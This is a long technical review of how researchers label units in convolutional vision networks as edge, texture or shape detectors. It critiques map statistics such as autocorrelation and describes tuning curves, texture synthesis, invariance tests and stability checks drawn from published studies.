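Trained networks respond to image structure that these statistics leave out. In *Correspondence of Deep Neural Networks and the Brain for Visual Textures*, Laskar, Sanchez Giraldo and Schwartz (2018) presented a version of AlexNet with 225 images of textures and 225 noise images. They made the noise by randomising the phases of the textures, which kept the power at each frequency, and therefore the autocorrelation, the same. For each unit, they subtracted the response to noise from the response to texture and divided the result by the sum of the two responses. The average was −0.04 in the first layer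 and 0.18 in the second. Recordings from monkeys show a similar change, from about 0 in the first visual area to about 0.12 in the second, although the textures that produced the largest effects differed between the network and the monkeys. Autocorrelation can't explain why the second-layer units respond more to the textures, because it is the same in the noise.

### Richer texture statistics

Researchers who synthesise textures encountered this limit long ago. To test a set of statistics, they measure it on a photograph of, say, pebbles, then adjust an image of random noise until its statistics match the photograph's. If the result looks like pebbles, the statistics have captured the texture.

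Javier Portilla and Eero Simoncelli published the best-known handcrafted set of texture statistics in 2000. *The role of scene summary statistics in object recognition* sorts these statistics into four groups. The first describes the distribution of luminance, and the second uses local autocorrelation to capture patterns that repeat. The third records which structures occur together across positions, orientations and scales. Portilla and Simoncelli explicitly added the fourth, which records how phases relate across scales. Autocorrelation is therefore the basis of only one of the four groups.

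Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, replaced the handcrafted set with correlations between the units of VGG-19, a network trained to recognise objects. If F(i, m) is the activation of unit i at position m, the Gram matrix of a layer is

G(i, j) = Σ F(i, m) · F(j, m)

where the sum runs over all positions. An entry is large when units i and j respond strongly in the same places, wherever those places are. Autocorrelation compares one map with a shifted copy of itself, whereas the Gram matrix compares different maps without shifting them.

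Matching only the lowest layer gave images close to noise with the right power spectrum. Matching layers up to the fourth pooling stage gave textures that Gatys and colleagues considered almost indistinguishable from the originals, although very regular ones such as brick walls sometimes failed. The full set had about 852,000 numbers, but 177,000 worked nearly as well. Even matching only the average activation of 1,024 units produced textures they call interesting. An average activation contains no information about where in the map the unit responded. Much of what identifies a texture is therefore which units respond, and a rule that uses only the layout of each map misses this.

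The Gram matrix doesn't label individual units either. A unit's own entry, G(i, i), is the sum of its squared activations, which measures how strongly it responds. The matrix describes a texture through thousands of relations between units, and there is no obvious way to decide from them which units are texture detectors.

The units do not have to be trained either. Gatys and colleagues reported that synthesis failed when they gave the same network random weights, and concluded that learned filters were crucial. Ustyuzhaninov, Brendel and colleagues disputed this in *Texture Synthesis Using Shallow Convolutional Networks with Random Filters* (2016). They used a single layer of random filters, in eight sizes from 3 to 55 pixels wide, and produced textures that often matched VGG-19's in quality. They suspect that the earlier attempt failed because the optimiser stopped too soon. In a separate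 test, they took ten patches from each of ten textures and compared their Gram matrices. The random filters separated patches of different textures about as well as VGG-19 did.

Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues judged quality partly by eye, and they acknowledge that their textures varied less from one sample to the next. But *GramStatTexNet* (DuTell, Yun and colleagues, 2026) later supported their result. It compared several methods using automatic measures of image similarity, and the random filters did slightly better than the paper's own model, though they needed 18 times as many statistics. A statistic can therefore describe textures very well without showing that any unit has learned to detect them.

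DuTell and colleagues computed a Gram matrix on a fixed bank of Gabor-like filters, so they knew which scale, orientation and colour each filter responds to and could remove groups of statistics to see what was lost. The 1,758 statistics closest to the Portilla–Simoncelli set preserved only a coarse resemblance to the texture. Most of the useful information lay in correlations between filters that differ in several properties at once, such as scale and orientation. Many of the statistics were redundant, since removing even the largest group, of 15,336, did little visible damage. The comparison of methods used no human raters. Gatys's method did best on measures based on deep networks, and DuTell's did best on most of the classical ones.

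In *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026) tested how well Gram matrices match the way people group textures. They used 12 networks and 5,640 photographs that people had sorted into 47 classes, such as "striped" and "woven". They computed Gram matrices at five depths in each network, used a clustering algorithm to sort the photographs into 47 groups, and measured how much information the groups gave about the human classes. A perfect match would give 5.5 bits. The best result was about 2.7 bits, the same as sorting the classes without error into six or seven groups of equal size. Deeper layers generally matched the human classes better.

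The shortfall could come partly from the clustering, since a classifier trained on the labels might recover distinctions that the clustering missed. Images in the same class may also look quite different, because the classes are words. Photographs of a zebra and a barcode, for example, may both be "striped". De Paolis and colleagues also found no correlation between a network's result and its Brain-Score, a benchmark of how well networks predict brain activity and behaviour in object recognition. But with only 12 networks, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.58 to be statistically significant, so they could have missed a moderate one.

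People can often tell a real scene from a synthetic image that matches its statistics. *Image content is more important than Bouma's Law for scene metamers* tested images synthesised using Portilla–Simoncelli statistics or VGG-19. With both methods, observers could tell the synthetic version from the original more easily for scene-like images than for texture-like ones. Even hundreds of thousands of numbers don't fully capture a scene's appearance, so we shouldn't expect two to capture much of it.

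### A texture detector need not have a textured map

A label is supposed to describe what the unit responds to, but the statistics describe the pattern in the unit's map, which can be quite different from the pattern in the image.

A unit that detects fur responds wherever there is fur. In a photograph of a dog on a lawn, its activation map is therefore a smooth blob in the shape of the dog, even though the hairs are fine and repetitive. The less the unit's response depends on the exact position of each hair, the smoother the map will be.

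A row of 16 pixels, 0000010101010000, shows the same thing in numbers. It represents a patch of fine texture on a plain background. The first of two units responds at a pixel if the brightness changes on both sides of it, so it does not respond to a single step. The second is the upward-step detector from the last section, which subtracts each value from the one to its right.

| Unit | Map | Lag 1 | Lag 2 |
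|---|---|---|---|
| Texture | 0000011111110000 | 0.75 | 0.49 |
| Upward step | 0000101010100000 | −0.33 | 0.67 |

The texture unit's map is a solid block, and the edge unit's map is striped. The better rule suggested in the last section checks for high autocorrelation beyond lag 1 before testing the gradient. With a threshold of 0.6 at lag 2, that rule labels the edge unit a texture detector and rejects the texture unit. The calculation is correct, since the edge unit's map is more textured than the texture unit's.

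The problem is worse for semantic labels. A dog detector, a fur detector and a unit that responds to brown patches may all produce the same blob in their activation maps for a photograph of a brown dog. Any statistic computed from the map alone must then give all three units the same score. A single dog detector will also produce one blob for a photograph of one dog and five for a photograph of five dogs, so its score changes even though it is still detecting dogs.

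*Multi-Objective Software Suite of Two-Dimensional Shape Descriptors for Object-Based Image Analysis* (Baraldi and Soares, 2017) recommends using several summary statistics together to describe objects in satellite images, because two different objects can share the same value of any one statistic. This helps when the objects differ measurably, but not with three identical blobs, because the information that separates the units is in the images that produced the blobs.

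The network does contain information about categories. Gatys and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the Gram matrices of the last pooling layer, and the correct object was among its top five predictions for 87.7 percent of images, compared with 88.6 percent for the full network. The Gram matrix discards all information about position, so the classifier must have relied on which units were active together. But Gatys and colleagues had to train it on labelled images to connect those combinations to objects.

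### What else changes the numbers

Even as descriptions of a map, the two statistics depend on several things besides the unit's role.

**Map resolution.** A coarse map can't show fine repeats and can show false patterns, even when a researcher converts lags into image pixels. If a response repeats every 10 pixels but the map samples it every 8 pixels, the response appears to repeat every 40 pixels.

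Overlapping receptive fields can produce autocorrelation even when the image has no pattern, because neighbouring positions share many of the same pixels. If a unit averages k pixels with equal weights and moves in steps of s, its lag-1 autocorrelation on pure noise is (k − s)/k. In the first pooling layer of Zhou and colleagues' scene network, receptive fields are 19 pixels wide and 8 apart, so equal weights would give 11/19, or 0.58, on noise. With independent random weights, the effect averages out to zero because positive and negative products cancel. The effect is largest for smooth filters and average pooling.

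In almost all photographs, nearby pixels are similar, and power falls steeply with frequency. *Contrast Negation and Texture Synthesis Differentially Disrupt Natural Texture Appearance* measured this fall in eight pictures of fruit and vegetables and eight of abstract paintings. The average exponents were −2.36 and −2.20, which did not differ significantly. The smoothness of the images also makes a unit's map smoother. For example, a unit that subtracts each pixel from its neighbour has a lag-1 autocorrelation of −0.50 on pure noise, before rectification. The same unit scores about −0.03 on images where the correlation between pixels is 0.95 at a distance of one and shrinks by the same factor with each further step. A researcher can estimate how much of a map's smoothness comes from the images by running the same units on noise.

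**Rectification.** Setting negative values to zero changes the autocorrelation. Cheng, Gadelha and colleagues (2019), in *A Bayesian Perspective on the Deep Image Prior*, give a formula for the covariance after rectification when the values follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero. If we subtract the mean, as the labelling rule does, an autocorrelation of c becomes

[sin θ + (π − θ) · cos θ − 1] / (π − 1), where cos θ = c.

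Rectification lowers a value of 0.9 only to 0.87 and 0.5 to 0.43, but it shrinks −0.5 to −0.31 and −1 to −0.47. It therefore hides much of the alternation that would identify stripes. A threshold chosen on values before rectification doesn't apply to values after it.

Researchers often upsample a late-layer map to the size of the photograph so that they can overlay the two. Statistics computed on the enlarged map mostly reflect the enlargement. Repeating each value m times along a row makes (m − 1)/m of all neighbouring pairs identical, so the autocorrelation changes from ρ to (m − 1 + ρ)/m. A 7 by 7 map of pure noise has an average ρ near 0, but enlarging it to 224 by 224 (m = 32) raises the average to about 0.97. Cheng and colleagues found a similar effect inside networks with upsampling layers, which produced long-distance correlations even with random weights and pure noise as input.

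Gatys and colleagues rescaled the weights of VGG-19 so that every unit had an average activation of 1, without changing the network's output. Such a rescaling could change labels based on the raw gradient, so the maps have to be normalised before labelling.

**Borders.** Gatys and colleagues also noticed that a small yellow box in the corner of a source image kept reappearing near the same corner of their synthesised textures, even though the Gram matrix stores no positions. They found that some maps from the third block of VGG-19 onwards were active only along the border, and suggested that the zeros added around each map cause this. Such a map looks like a thin bright frame, so the generic rule could easily label the unit an edge detector, although it responds only to the image border. Cropping the outer positions before computing the statistics removes most of this problem.

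### Checking whether the labels are stable

A researcher who still wants to use the rule can check how much the labels depend on arbitrary choices. None of the checks below shows that a label is correct, but a label that fails them isn't worth testing further.

The simplest check is a threshold sweep, which repeats the labelling at many thresholds and plots the number of units in each class. If the scores form two clusters with a gap between them, the counts will hardly change as the threshold moves through the gap. If the scores form a single hump, a threshold in the middle separates nearly identical units, and the class sizes depend on where the researcher put it.

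Resampling the images tests whether the labels depend on which photographs were included. In a bootstrap, the researcher draws a new set of the same size from the original images, allowing repeats, labels the units again, and repeats this process a hundred times or more. Suppose a unit's average autocorrelation is 0.52, with a standard error of 0.03, and the threshold for the "texture" label is 0.50. The unit will lose that label in about a quarter of the resamples.

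*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) applied this check to circuits in language models, which are sets of connections that researchers consider responsible for a particular behaviour. It measured overlap by the Jaccard index, the number of connections that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Across three models and three tasks, the average index under bootstrap resampling was 0.561, about what two lists of 100 units would have if they shared 72. Changing the settings could lower the overlap further. In one model and task, different averaging and intervention methods reduced the overlap with the typical circuit to 0.086.

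These results concern connections in language models, so the numbers don't transfer to labels for image units. But both procedures average a noisy score over a limited set of inputs and then apply a cut-off, and Méloux and colleagues argue that these steps turn small fluctuations into large differences. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average index is at least 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. A study of unit labels could report the same index for each class.

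Retraining the network from a different random start shows whether the result depends on the architecture and data or on one training run. Unit 17 in one network has no particular relation to unit 17 in another, so the researcher has to compare the proportions of units in each class, unless they first match units by their responses. If 40 percent of units are labelled "texture" in one run and 15 percent in the next, neither number describes the architecture.

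The most important baseline is an untrained network. The share of its units that the rule labels as texture detectors is roughly what the architecture, the images and the processing produce without any learning. The thresholds have to be absolute values taken from the trained network, because percentiles computed within each network would force the same shares in both.

Laskar and colleagues included such a control in their experiment on textures and noise. When they kept the trained first layer and randomised only the second, the second layer's average preference for texture fell from 0.18 to 0.05, but it was still significantly higher than the first layer's. When they randomised both layers, it fell to 0.01. So untrained units can show a small preference for texture if the layer below has been trained. A study that labels late units should therefore randomise one layer at a time as well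 as the whole network.

Shuffling the positions within each map keeps the values but destroys their arrangement. This gives a baseline lag-1 autocorrelation near zero, with a spread that depends on the size of the map. For a single 6 by 6 map, the standard deviation is roughly 0.17, so a value of 0.3 could easily be chance. But any smooth map will beat this baseline, and smoothness can come from the images or from overlapping receptive fields.

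A stricter version of the test randomises the map's Fourier phases but keeps its power spectrum. By the Wiener–Khinchin theorem, this leaves every autocorrelation and the mean squared gradient unchanged. Any label based on these statistics therefore stays the same, including "edge detector" for a map that no longer contains any edges. If the label is supposed to depend on edges, the researcher needs a statistic that changes under this test.

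### What the statistics can support

The two statistics are still useful for describing maps. For example, a researcher can report that a unit's maps for a given set of photographs have a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.6 and repeat every four positions. Reporting both the squared gradient and the lag-1 autocorrelation is redundant because of the identity, so it is better to report one of them along with the autocorrelation at several longer lags and the distance in pixels that each lag covers.

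They can also help researchers choose which units to examine. In a layer of 512 units, researchers can use them to quickly find units that never respond, units that respond only at the border, and units with striped maps that might be worth testing with gratings. But screening will miss some units. For example, a search for texture detectors that keeps only units with textured maps would discard the fur detector, so researchers should also test a random sample of the rejected units.

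The two statistics are most useful for comparing networks that differ in one respect. If two networks have the same architecture and are tested on the same images with the same processing, then map resolution, borders and the images themselves affect both alike, so a difference that appears across several training runs probably comes from the training. The filter comparison by Kihara and colleagues would come closer to this standard if it included an ordinary network trained on the lightly altered photographs.

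## How can edge, texture and shape selectivity be tested directly?

A researcher can test which property of an image a unit responds to by making images that differ in one property at a time and recording the unit's response to each. An activation map for a photograph can't show this, because the photograph presents all its properties at once. Hubel and Wiesel varied images this way when recording from neurons in cats. The method is easier to use on a network, because a unit doesn't fatigue and always gives the same response to the same image.

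### Tuning curves

A tuning curve plots a unit's response against one property of the stimulus. To test for an edge detector, the researcher can rotate a boundary between light and dark in ten-degree steps and look for a peak at one orientation. The researcher can then check the rest of the edge detector's definition by moving the boundary and by replacing it with a uniform patch.

The ten curve detectors in a middle layer of InceptionV1, a network trained on ImageNet's large collection of labelled photographs, are among the most closely studied units. Researchers tested them with drawings of curves, varying orientation and curvature together, as well as colour and whether the curve enclosed a filled shape. The best drawings raised a unit's response up to 24 standard deviations above its average for photographs. The response faded gradually as the curve turned away from the unit's preferred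 orientation, and as one unit stopped responding another began, so together the ten cover nearly all orientations. Each unit responded to curves with a wide range of radii, and brightness, texture and colour made little difference. This combination of selectivity and invariance meets the requirements for the label "shape detector", at least for a very simple shape.

The drawings show that the units respond to curves themselves, rather than to objects that often appear with curves in photographs. Many of the photographs that most excite unit 379, one of the ten, show clocks, but the unit also responds to the drawings, which contain curves and no clocks. The investigators also started from random noise and adjusted the pixels to make the unit respond as strongly as possible, and the result was always a picture of curves.

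The unit might instead respond to any line with roughly the right orientation, since straight edges weakly excite curve detectors. To test this, the researchers drew angles made of two straight lines, then rounded the corner in stages until each angle became an arc. The strongest response rose at every stage, as expected if the unit prefers curves.

Ruling out a second, unrelated role for a unit is harder. One investigator sorted more than 800 photographs by eye into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and curves facing the wrong way, without seeing how strongly unit 379 had responded. The photographs came in equal numbers from every level of response. Those that drew strong responses reliably showed curves. But the unit is active in only 11 percent of cases, usually weakly, and the investigator could see no curve in many of the weak cases.

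How much this matters depends on whether we count the images that activate the unit or add up their activations. Suppose 100 images each drive a unit to 1 and two images each drive it to 100. The weak responses make up 98 percent of the active cases but only a third of the total activation, and the total is a better guide to what later layers receive. Measured by total activation, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 percent of unit 379's output. The investigators attribute much of the rest to faint curves that the human sorter missed. They support this with pictures of what the units in the layer below contributed to each response. Some of those units are curve detectors themselves, so such a picture may look curved even when the photograph contains no curve. There is therefore much stronger evidence that the unit responds to curves than that it responds only to curves.

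In the drawings, changes in orientation or curvature that a person could barely see sometimes moved the unit's response by several standard deviations. The smooth tuning curve describes the unit's average behaviour, and responses to individual images can be far from the curve.

Photographs are still needed alongside drawings. When tested with drawn curves, unit 406, one layer further on, looks like a detector for upward-facing curves, with puzzling responses at two other angles. The photographs that activate it show the tops of cups and pans seen at a slant. A researcher who had used only drawn curves would have labelled it wrongly, or at least too generally.

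### Shapes from monkey experiments

Researchers drew the curve detector stimuli with a hypothesis already in mind, but surveying a whole network requires one set of stimuli that suits many units. Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018), in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, took such a set from experiments on V4 in monkeys. It contains 362 images, made from 51 simple silhouettes at up to eight rotations each. They showed these images to AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, and recorded the responses of all 22,096 of its distinct units.

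They then asked whether a simple rule could predict each unit's responses. Take a point on the outline of a shape, let a be its direction from the shape's centre, and let c be the curvature there, from concave to sharply convex. The rule gives the point the value

exp[−(a − μₐ)² / 2σₐ²] · exp[−(c − μ꜀)² / 2σ꜀²]

where μₐ and μ꜀ are the preferred direction and curvature, and σₐ and σ꜀ set how far a point may stray from them. For unit 113 in the second convolutional layer, the best fit was a sharp point at the upper left. The rule's predictions had a correlation of 0.78 with the unit's actual responses, so it accounted for about 61 percent of their variation. All eight of the unit's favourite shapes had such a point, and its eight least favourite had none.

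Pospisil and colleagues ran two controls that were missing for the threshold rules in the earlier sections. When they shuffled each unit's responses among the 362 shapes, 99 percent of units had a correlation below 0.07, so the rule does not fit arbitrary responses well. In a network with random weights, about 14 percent of units still had a correlation above 0.5, although none matched the highest correlations in the trained network. A correlation of 0.5 is therefore weak evidence that a unit has learned anything about shape.

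They also moved the shapes away from the centre of the receptive field. Unit 113 kept responding strongly, but small shifts changed its ranking of the shapes. A unit that responds to a short slanted edge in one place could behave like this, because moving the shapes brings different parts of their outlines to that place. "Prefers a sharp point at the upper left" therefore describes unit 113 accurately only when the shapes are centred. Units in the fourth convolutional layer kept their rankings over longer distances, on average, so this kind of label fits them better.

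The stimuli also limit the result. Thirteen percent of units didn't respond to any of the 362 shapes, and another 7 percent responded to just one. In the last layers, the range of responses to photographs was two to three times as wide as the range for silhouettes. Because every silhouette was plain white on black, the test can't show whether a unit that prefers a certain outline would respond even more to a certain texture.

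### Units that fit none of the labels

Direct tests sometimes find units that nobody would have thought to look for. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes fifteen units in InceptionV1 that respond when one side of the receptive field contains a fine pattern and the other a coarse one. In photographs, this often happens where a sharply focused object, such as the feathers on a hummingbird's head, meets a blurred background.

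Researchers tested high-low frequency detectors with images that had a fine pattern on one side and a coarse pattern on the other. They rotated the images and varied the ratio between the two frequencies. Each unit responded to a limited range of orientations, and together the units covered the full circle. In the layer below, one group of units responds to fine patterns and another to coarse ones. Each detector's weights produce its selectivity by adding one group's output and subtracting the other's on one side of the receptive field, and doing the reverse on the other side.

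The generic rule would probably mislabel such a unit as an edge detector, because its activation map for the hummingbird would probably show a thin line along part of the bird's outline. The unit is not an edge detector by the definition used here, since the two sides can have the same average brightness and colour. It is not a texture detector, because it matters which side the fine pattern is on. It is not a shape or semantic detector either, because it doesn't respond to any particular arrangement of contours or category of object. Nor is it a detector of object boundaries, since it also responds to the change from brushed metal to shiny screen on a single music player.

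Similar units appear in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a version of ResNet-50, always about 30 percent of the way through the network. So they aren't specific to one training run, and a scheme with four labels will mislabel them in many networks.

The four labels also leave out blur. In *Artiphysiology reveals visual preferences underlying V4-like blur selectivity*, Entezari and Bair blurred each of the same 362 silhouettes to seven levels, from none to extreme, giving 2,534 images. In AlexNet's second convolutional layer, 28 percent of the 256 units gave their single strongest response at an intermediate level of blur. That could be an accident of one shape, so they added two criteria. Under the lax criterion, a unit's average response to all shapes at its best blur level had to exceed its averages with no blur and with maximum blur. Under the strict criterion, that average had to exceed the unit's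 highest single response with no blur or with maximum blur. Twenty-eight units met the lax criterion, and seven of those met the strict one.

Entezari and Bair examined the photographs that most strongly activated the seven units and found more than one kind of selectivity. Several units responded most to regions that were entirely out of focus, one to gradual shading, as on a rounded surface, and another to a boundary between a blurred region and a textured one. They then inspected the photographs that most strongly activated each of the 256 units and judged that 36 units responded mainly to boundaries between blur and texture. The strict criterion had identified only one of these 36, and the lax criterion several more. Blurring a whole silhouette can raise the response in one half of such a unit's receptive field and lower it in the other, so the average may show no peak.

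The count of 36 is based on judgement by eye. But *High-Low Frequency Detectors* also reports units in AlexNet's second convolutional layer, and the two descriptions are so similar that they probably refer to the same family. A negative result from a tuning curve may only mean that the stimuli lacked the feature the unit prefers. One unit in the same layer was suppressed by nearly every silhouette at every level of blur, but the silhouettes were all grey and the unit turned out to prefer a boundary between green and red.

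### Invariance as a definition

With tuning curves, the researcher has to decide in advance which properties to vary. In *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018) instead use an optimiser to find which changes to an image don't affect a unit's response. They start from the difference between simple and complex cells. Both respond best to a small striped patch, so a search for the single best image gives the same picture for each. Only a set of images can show that the complex cell responds to the stripes in any position.

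Cadena and colleagues therefore start with several images of random noise and adjust them all at once to maximise

Σ yᵢ + α Σ log P(xᵢ) + λ · min d(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here yᵢ is the unit's response to image xᵢ, and P(xᵢ) is the image's probability under a model of natural images. Including this probability discourages images that are just noise. The last term is the distance between the two most similar images in the set, measured in the activations of the layer below. A larger λ makes the images less similar. For each unit, Cadena and colleagues chose the largest λ that kept the average response above 90 percent of its maximum.

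The optimiser maximises the minimum distance between images because maximising the average can produce duplicates. For a complex cell, it could maximise the average by putting half of the images at one position of the stripes and half at the opposite position, which would give only two different images. Maximising the minimum distance spreads the images evenly over all positions.

Cadena and colleagues applied the method to the early and middle layers of VGG-19. One unit responded to a dark grid on a lighter background, and the optimiser could shift the grid, rotate it and change the background colour without reducing the response much. Another responded to a circular form of varying colour and size, as long as it stayed in the lower half of the receptive field. They call the first kind of unit a texture detector because its response doesn't depend on the pattern's position. They call the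 second a shape detector because the pattern has to stay in place, though small local deformations have little effect on the response.

Each definition comes with a measurement. For texture, they synthesise an image twice as wide as the receptive field so that every crop of it excites the unit as much as possible. The shift index is

average response to the crops / average response to the original set of images

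A grid detector scores near 1 because any crop of a large grid activates it. A detector for a circle at the lower edge scores much lower because no image can have that circle at the lower edge of every crop.

For shape, they take six of the unit's diverse images, average them in all 15 possible pairs and restore the contrast. The combination index is the average response to these blends divided by the average response to the six originals. Blending suits a unit that tolerates small shifts of each contour. Two striped patches a quarter of a cycle apart, for example, add up to another striped patch in between:

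cos x + sin x = √2 · cos(x − 45°)

Two grids at unrelated positions and angles, however, blend into a tangle, and the response of a grid detector drops.

A unit can score high on both indices, as a complex cell would. But in many layers of VGG-19, most clearly in the third block, units that scored high on one tended to score low on the other. The units formed a continuum, with most lying between the grid detector and the circle detector, so any threshold that divides them into two classes will separate some units that behave almost alike.

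In the early layers of ResNet-50, which was trained on the same task and photographs as VGG-19, Cadena and colleagues found almost no units that ignored the position of a pattern. A claim such as "early layers contain many texture detectors" may therefore be true of only some architectures. They also compared VGG-19 with a copy that had random weights. The trained units gave the same level of response to far more varied images, so training does produce invariance. This comparison covers only the total amount of invariance, not its division into texture and shape.

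The definitions work less well for deeper layers, which Cadena and colleagues did not test. For example, a unit that responds to a plate anywhere in a large receptive field is a shape detector by the definition given at the start. But a sheet covered with plates would excite it at every crop, so the shift index would class it as a texture detector. Cutting up the plates and scattering the pieces would distinguish it from a true texture detector, because only the plate detector should stop responding.

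Their work also shows that researchers can be misled by the common practice of looking for the image that maximises a unit's whole activation map instead of its response at one position. For a unit selective for a circle with rays, this method produced a field of slanted edges and no circle, because that pattern excites the unit a little everywhere. A researcher who saw only that image would have chosen the wrong label.

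### Pairs of images that share shape or texture

The tests so far use drawings or synthetic images, and a unit may behave differently with photographs. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Shape or Texture*, stayed closer to photographs by using style transfer, which repaints one picture in the texture of another, to give each photograph five textures. The repainted images can be paired so that they share either shape (two versions of the same photograph) or texture (different photographs repainted in the same way), but not both.

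If a unit responds to outlines, its responses to the two members of a same-shape pair should rise and fall together over many pairs. Call the responses zᵃ and zᵇ. For unit i the measure is their correlation,

ρᵢ = Cov(zᵢᵃ, zᵢᵇ) / √[Var(zᵢᵃ) · Var(zᵢᵇ)]

computed once over the same-shape pairs and once over the same-texture pairs. If the responses follow a normal distribution, the mutual information between them is at least −½ log(1 − ρᵢ²), so a high correlation means that the unit carries information about what the two images share.

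Up to this point the method could describe single units, and a list of both correlations for every unit would be useful evidence. Islam and colleagues go on to add the correlations over a whole layer, which gives one score for shape and one for texture. They put these, with a baseline score for everything else, through a softmax, a function that turns any set of scores into positive shares that add up to 100 percent. They describe the shares as percentages of neurons:

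| Stage of ResNet-50 | Shape, trained on photographs | Texture, trained on photographs | Shape, trained on stylised images | Texture, trained on stylised images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 42.2% | 12.5% | 42.2% |
| 2 | 14.1% | 40.2% | 14.1% | 40.6% |
| 3 | 14.6% | 39.5% | 14.8% | 39.5% |
| 4 | 15.3% | 37.9% | 17.7% | 34.7% |
| 5 | 17.0% | 33.8% | 26.2% | 23.3% |

Training on stylised images, where texture doesn't predict the right answer, changed the network's last two stages but barely changed the first three. The 17 percent figure for shape in stage 5 is a score for the whole layer, not a count of units that were individually tested and found to be shape detectors. A layer where every unit has a correlation of 0.5 gets the same score as one where half the units have 1 and the other half 0, even though the first layer has no specialists and the second has only specialists. The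 softmax also gives every category some share, however low its score.

Some of Islam and colleagues' own results show that the shares match their labels only loosely. BagNet-9 is a variant of ResNet-50 whose units each take input from a patch at most 9 pixels across, too small to contain the outline of most objects. Its shape count was still 276 out of 2,048, compared with 349 for the ordinary network. Much of the shape count must therefore come from something more local than an object's outline, perhaps short pieces of contour that survive the repainting. The texture share in the last stage also fell during training on photographs. Because the share was larger before the network had learned much, a large texture share can't be evidence that a network has learned to detect textures.

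In *On the Relationship Between Double Descent of CNNs and Shape/Texture Bias*, Iwase, Takahashi and colleagues (2025) used the same shares to study double descent, in which a network's error on new images falls, rises and then falls again during training. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a fifth of the labels deliberately wrong to strengthen the effect, and computed the shares in the last convolutional layer throughout training. The error's correlation with the shape share was 0.90 while the error first fell (epochs 2 to 12), 0.77 while it rose (epochs 12 to 41), and close to zero after that. The texture share showed the opposite pattern.

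The relationship is less regular than these figures suggest. With 60 percent of the labels wrong, the correlation with shape over the first two phases was −0.56, and with a different architecture, MobileNetV2, it was −0.51, so in those runs the shape share rose when the error fell. Iwase and colleagues summarise each run by a score that ignores the sign, so opposite relationships count equally as "synchronisation". For CIFAR-100 they give −0.689 in the text but 0.133 in a table. The study does show that, of the four layers examined, only the last shifted clearly during training. This fits the finding that stylised images mainly change the late stages, but none of these results show what any single unit detects.

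### Matching units to image descriptors

Researchers can test single units without making new images by measuring features of existing ones. Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi (2026) took this approach in *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction*, using networks trained on photographs of crops, weeds and flowers. They cut small patches from each photograph, most of them background, and described each patch with 338 numbers in 13 families. The edge family summarises the strength and direction of brightness gradients. The Gabor family records responses to striped filters of several frequencies. The Tamura family approximates the coarseness, contrast and directionality that people notice in a texture.

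The edge family is therefore closely related to the gradient in the generic rule, but Dalal and colleagues compute it on the image instead of the unit's map. This avoids the problem of the fur detector with a smooth map, because the patch of fur in the image still has its fine texture.

The procedure has two stages, with separate images for each. On 70 percent of the patches, they pick out those that drive a unit to at least 80 percent of its maximum and those that drive it to no more than 20 percent but above zero. A program then searches for a logical rule that separates the two groups, such as "the second Gabor value lies between 0.105 and 0.150". On the remaining 30 percent, they check whether patches that satisfy the rule excite the unit more than patches that don't. A pair of unit and family counts as validated if the difference is statistically significant and Cliff's delta is at least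 0.33. Cliff's delta is

δ = P(matching patch gives the higher response) − P(other patch gives the higher response)

so, leaving ties aside, 0.33 means that the matching patch wins about two comparisons in three.

With five sets of photographs, four architectures, three depths and five patch positions, there were 105,000 combinations to try. The program found a testable rule for 48,013 of them, and 13,164 of these (27.4 percent) passed. The pass rates for four of the families, by depth, were as follows.

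| Family | Middle layers | Later middle layers | Deep layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | 64.5% | not tested | not tested |
| Gabor | 60.9% | not tested | not tested |
| Tamura | 55.2% | 46.6% | 33.6% |
| Chebyshev–Fourier (spatial frequencies) | 54.4% | 33.8% | 18.0% |

Edge descriptors have a higher validation rate than Tamura descriptors, at 64.5 percent against 48.5 over all depths, but the gap shrinks from 16 points to about nine in the middle layers alone. Part of the overall gap comes from depth. Dalal and colleagues used a language model to choose which descriptor families to test in which layers, and it assigned edge and Gabor descriptors only to the middle layers, where validation rates are generally highest. They acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of descriptor family from the effect of depth.

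The held-out test improves on a threshold alone, because a rule that fits one set of patches by luck will usually fail on another. But a unit can pass while losing one comparison in three, which is far from the behaviour of a curve detector. The test also uses unaltered patches, so the unit may be responding to something that varies with the descriptor, such as whether the patch shows soil or leaves. Dalal and colleagues say that the associations don't show which features influence the network's decisions.

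A unit can also have several validated families, either because it responds to several properties or only because the descriptors overlap. A patch of evenly striped leaf has strong gradients in one direction, so it scores high on edge strength, some of the Gabor filters and Tamura's directionality. A unit that responds to such leaves could pass all three tests. Whether it was called an "edge detector" or a "texture detector" would then depend on which family the researcher reported. To choose between the labels, the researcher would have to show the unit an edge without the stripes.

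### When the answer changes with the test

Even a carefully controlled comparison can depend on its stimuli. In *Integrative characterization of the topography of V4 neural codes*, the investigators worked with a network trained to predict activity across V4 in monkeys. They showed it pictures of solid objects and of flat shapes with the same outlines, and computed for each of 3,048 sites

solid–flat index = (response to solid − response to flat) / the larger of the two

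A positive value means that the site prefers solid objects. They computed the index once for objects with shading alone and once for objects also covered in photographic textures, which they compared with flat patches of the same textures. At 787 sites, or 25.8 percent, the sign changed, so the site counted as preferring solid objects in one condition and flat ones in the other.

Some of these flips happen because the site's index is close to zero, the threshold between the two preferences. If a site responds with 0.50 to solid objects and 0.52 to flat ones, its index is −0.04, and a tiny change can reverse the sign. The investigators noticed that sites with an index between −0.1 and 0.1 were prone to flip, and in some maps they classed these sites as undecided. But the sites that flipped were clustered, which suggests that texture does alter the preference in some places. Each site also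 covers about 100 neurons, so a site could flip because different neurons dominate its response in each condition, even if no single neuron changes its preference.

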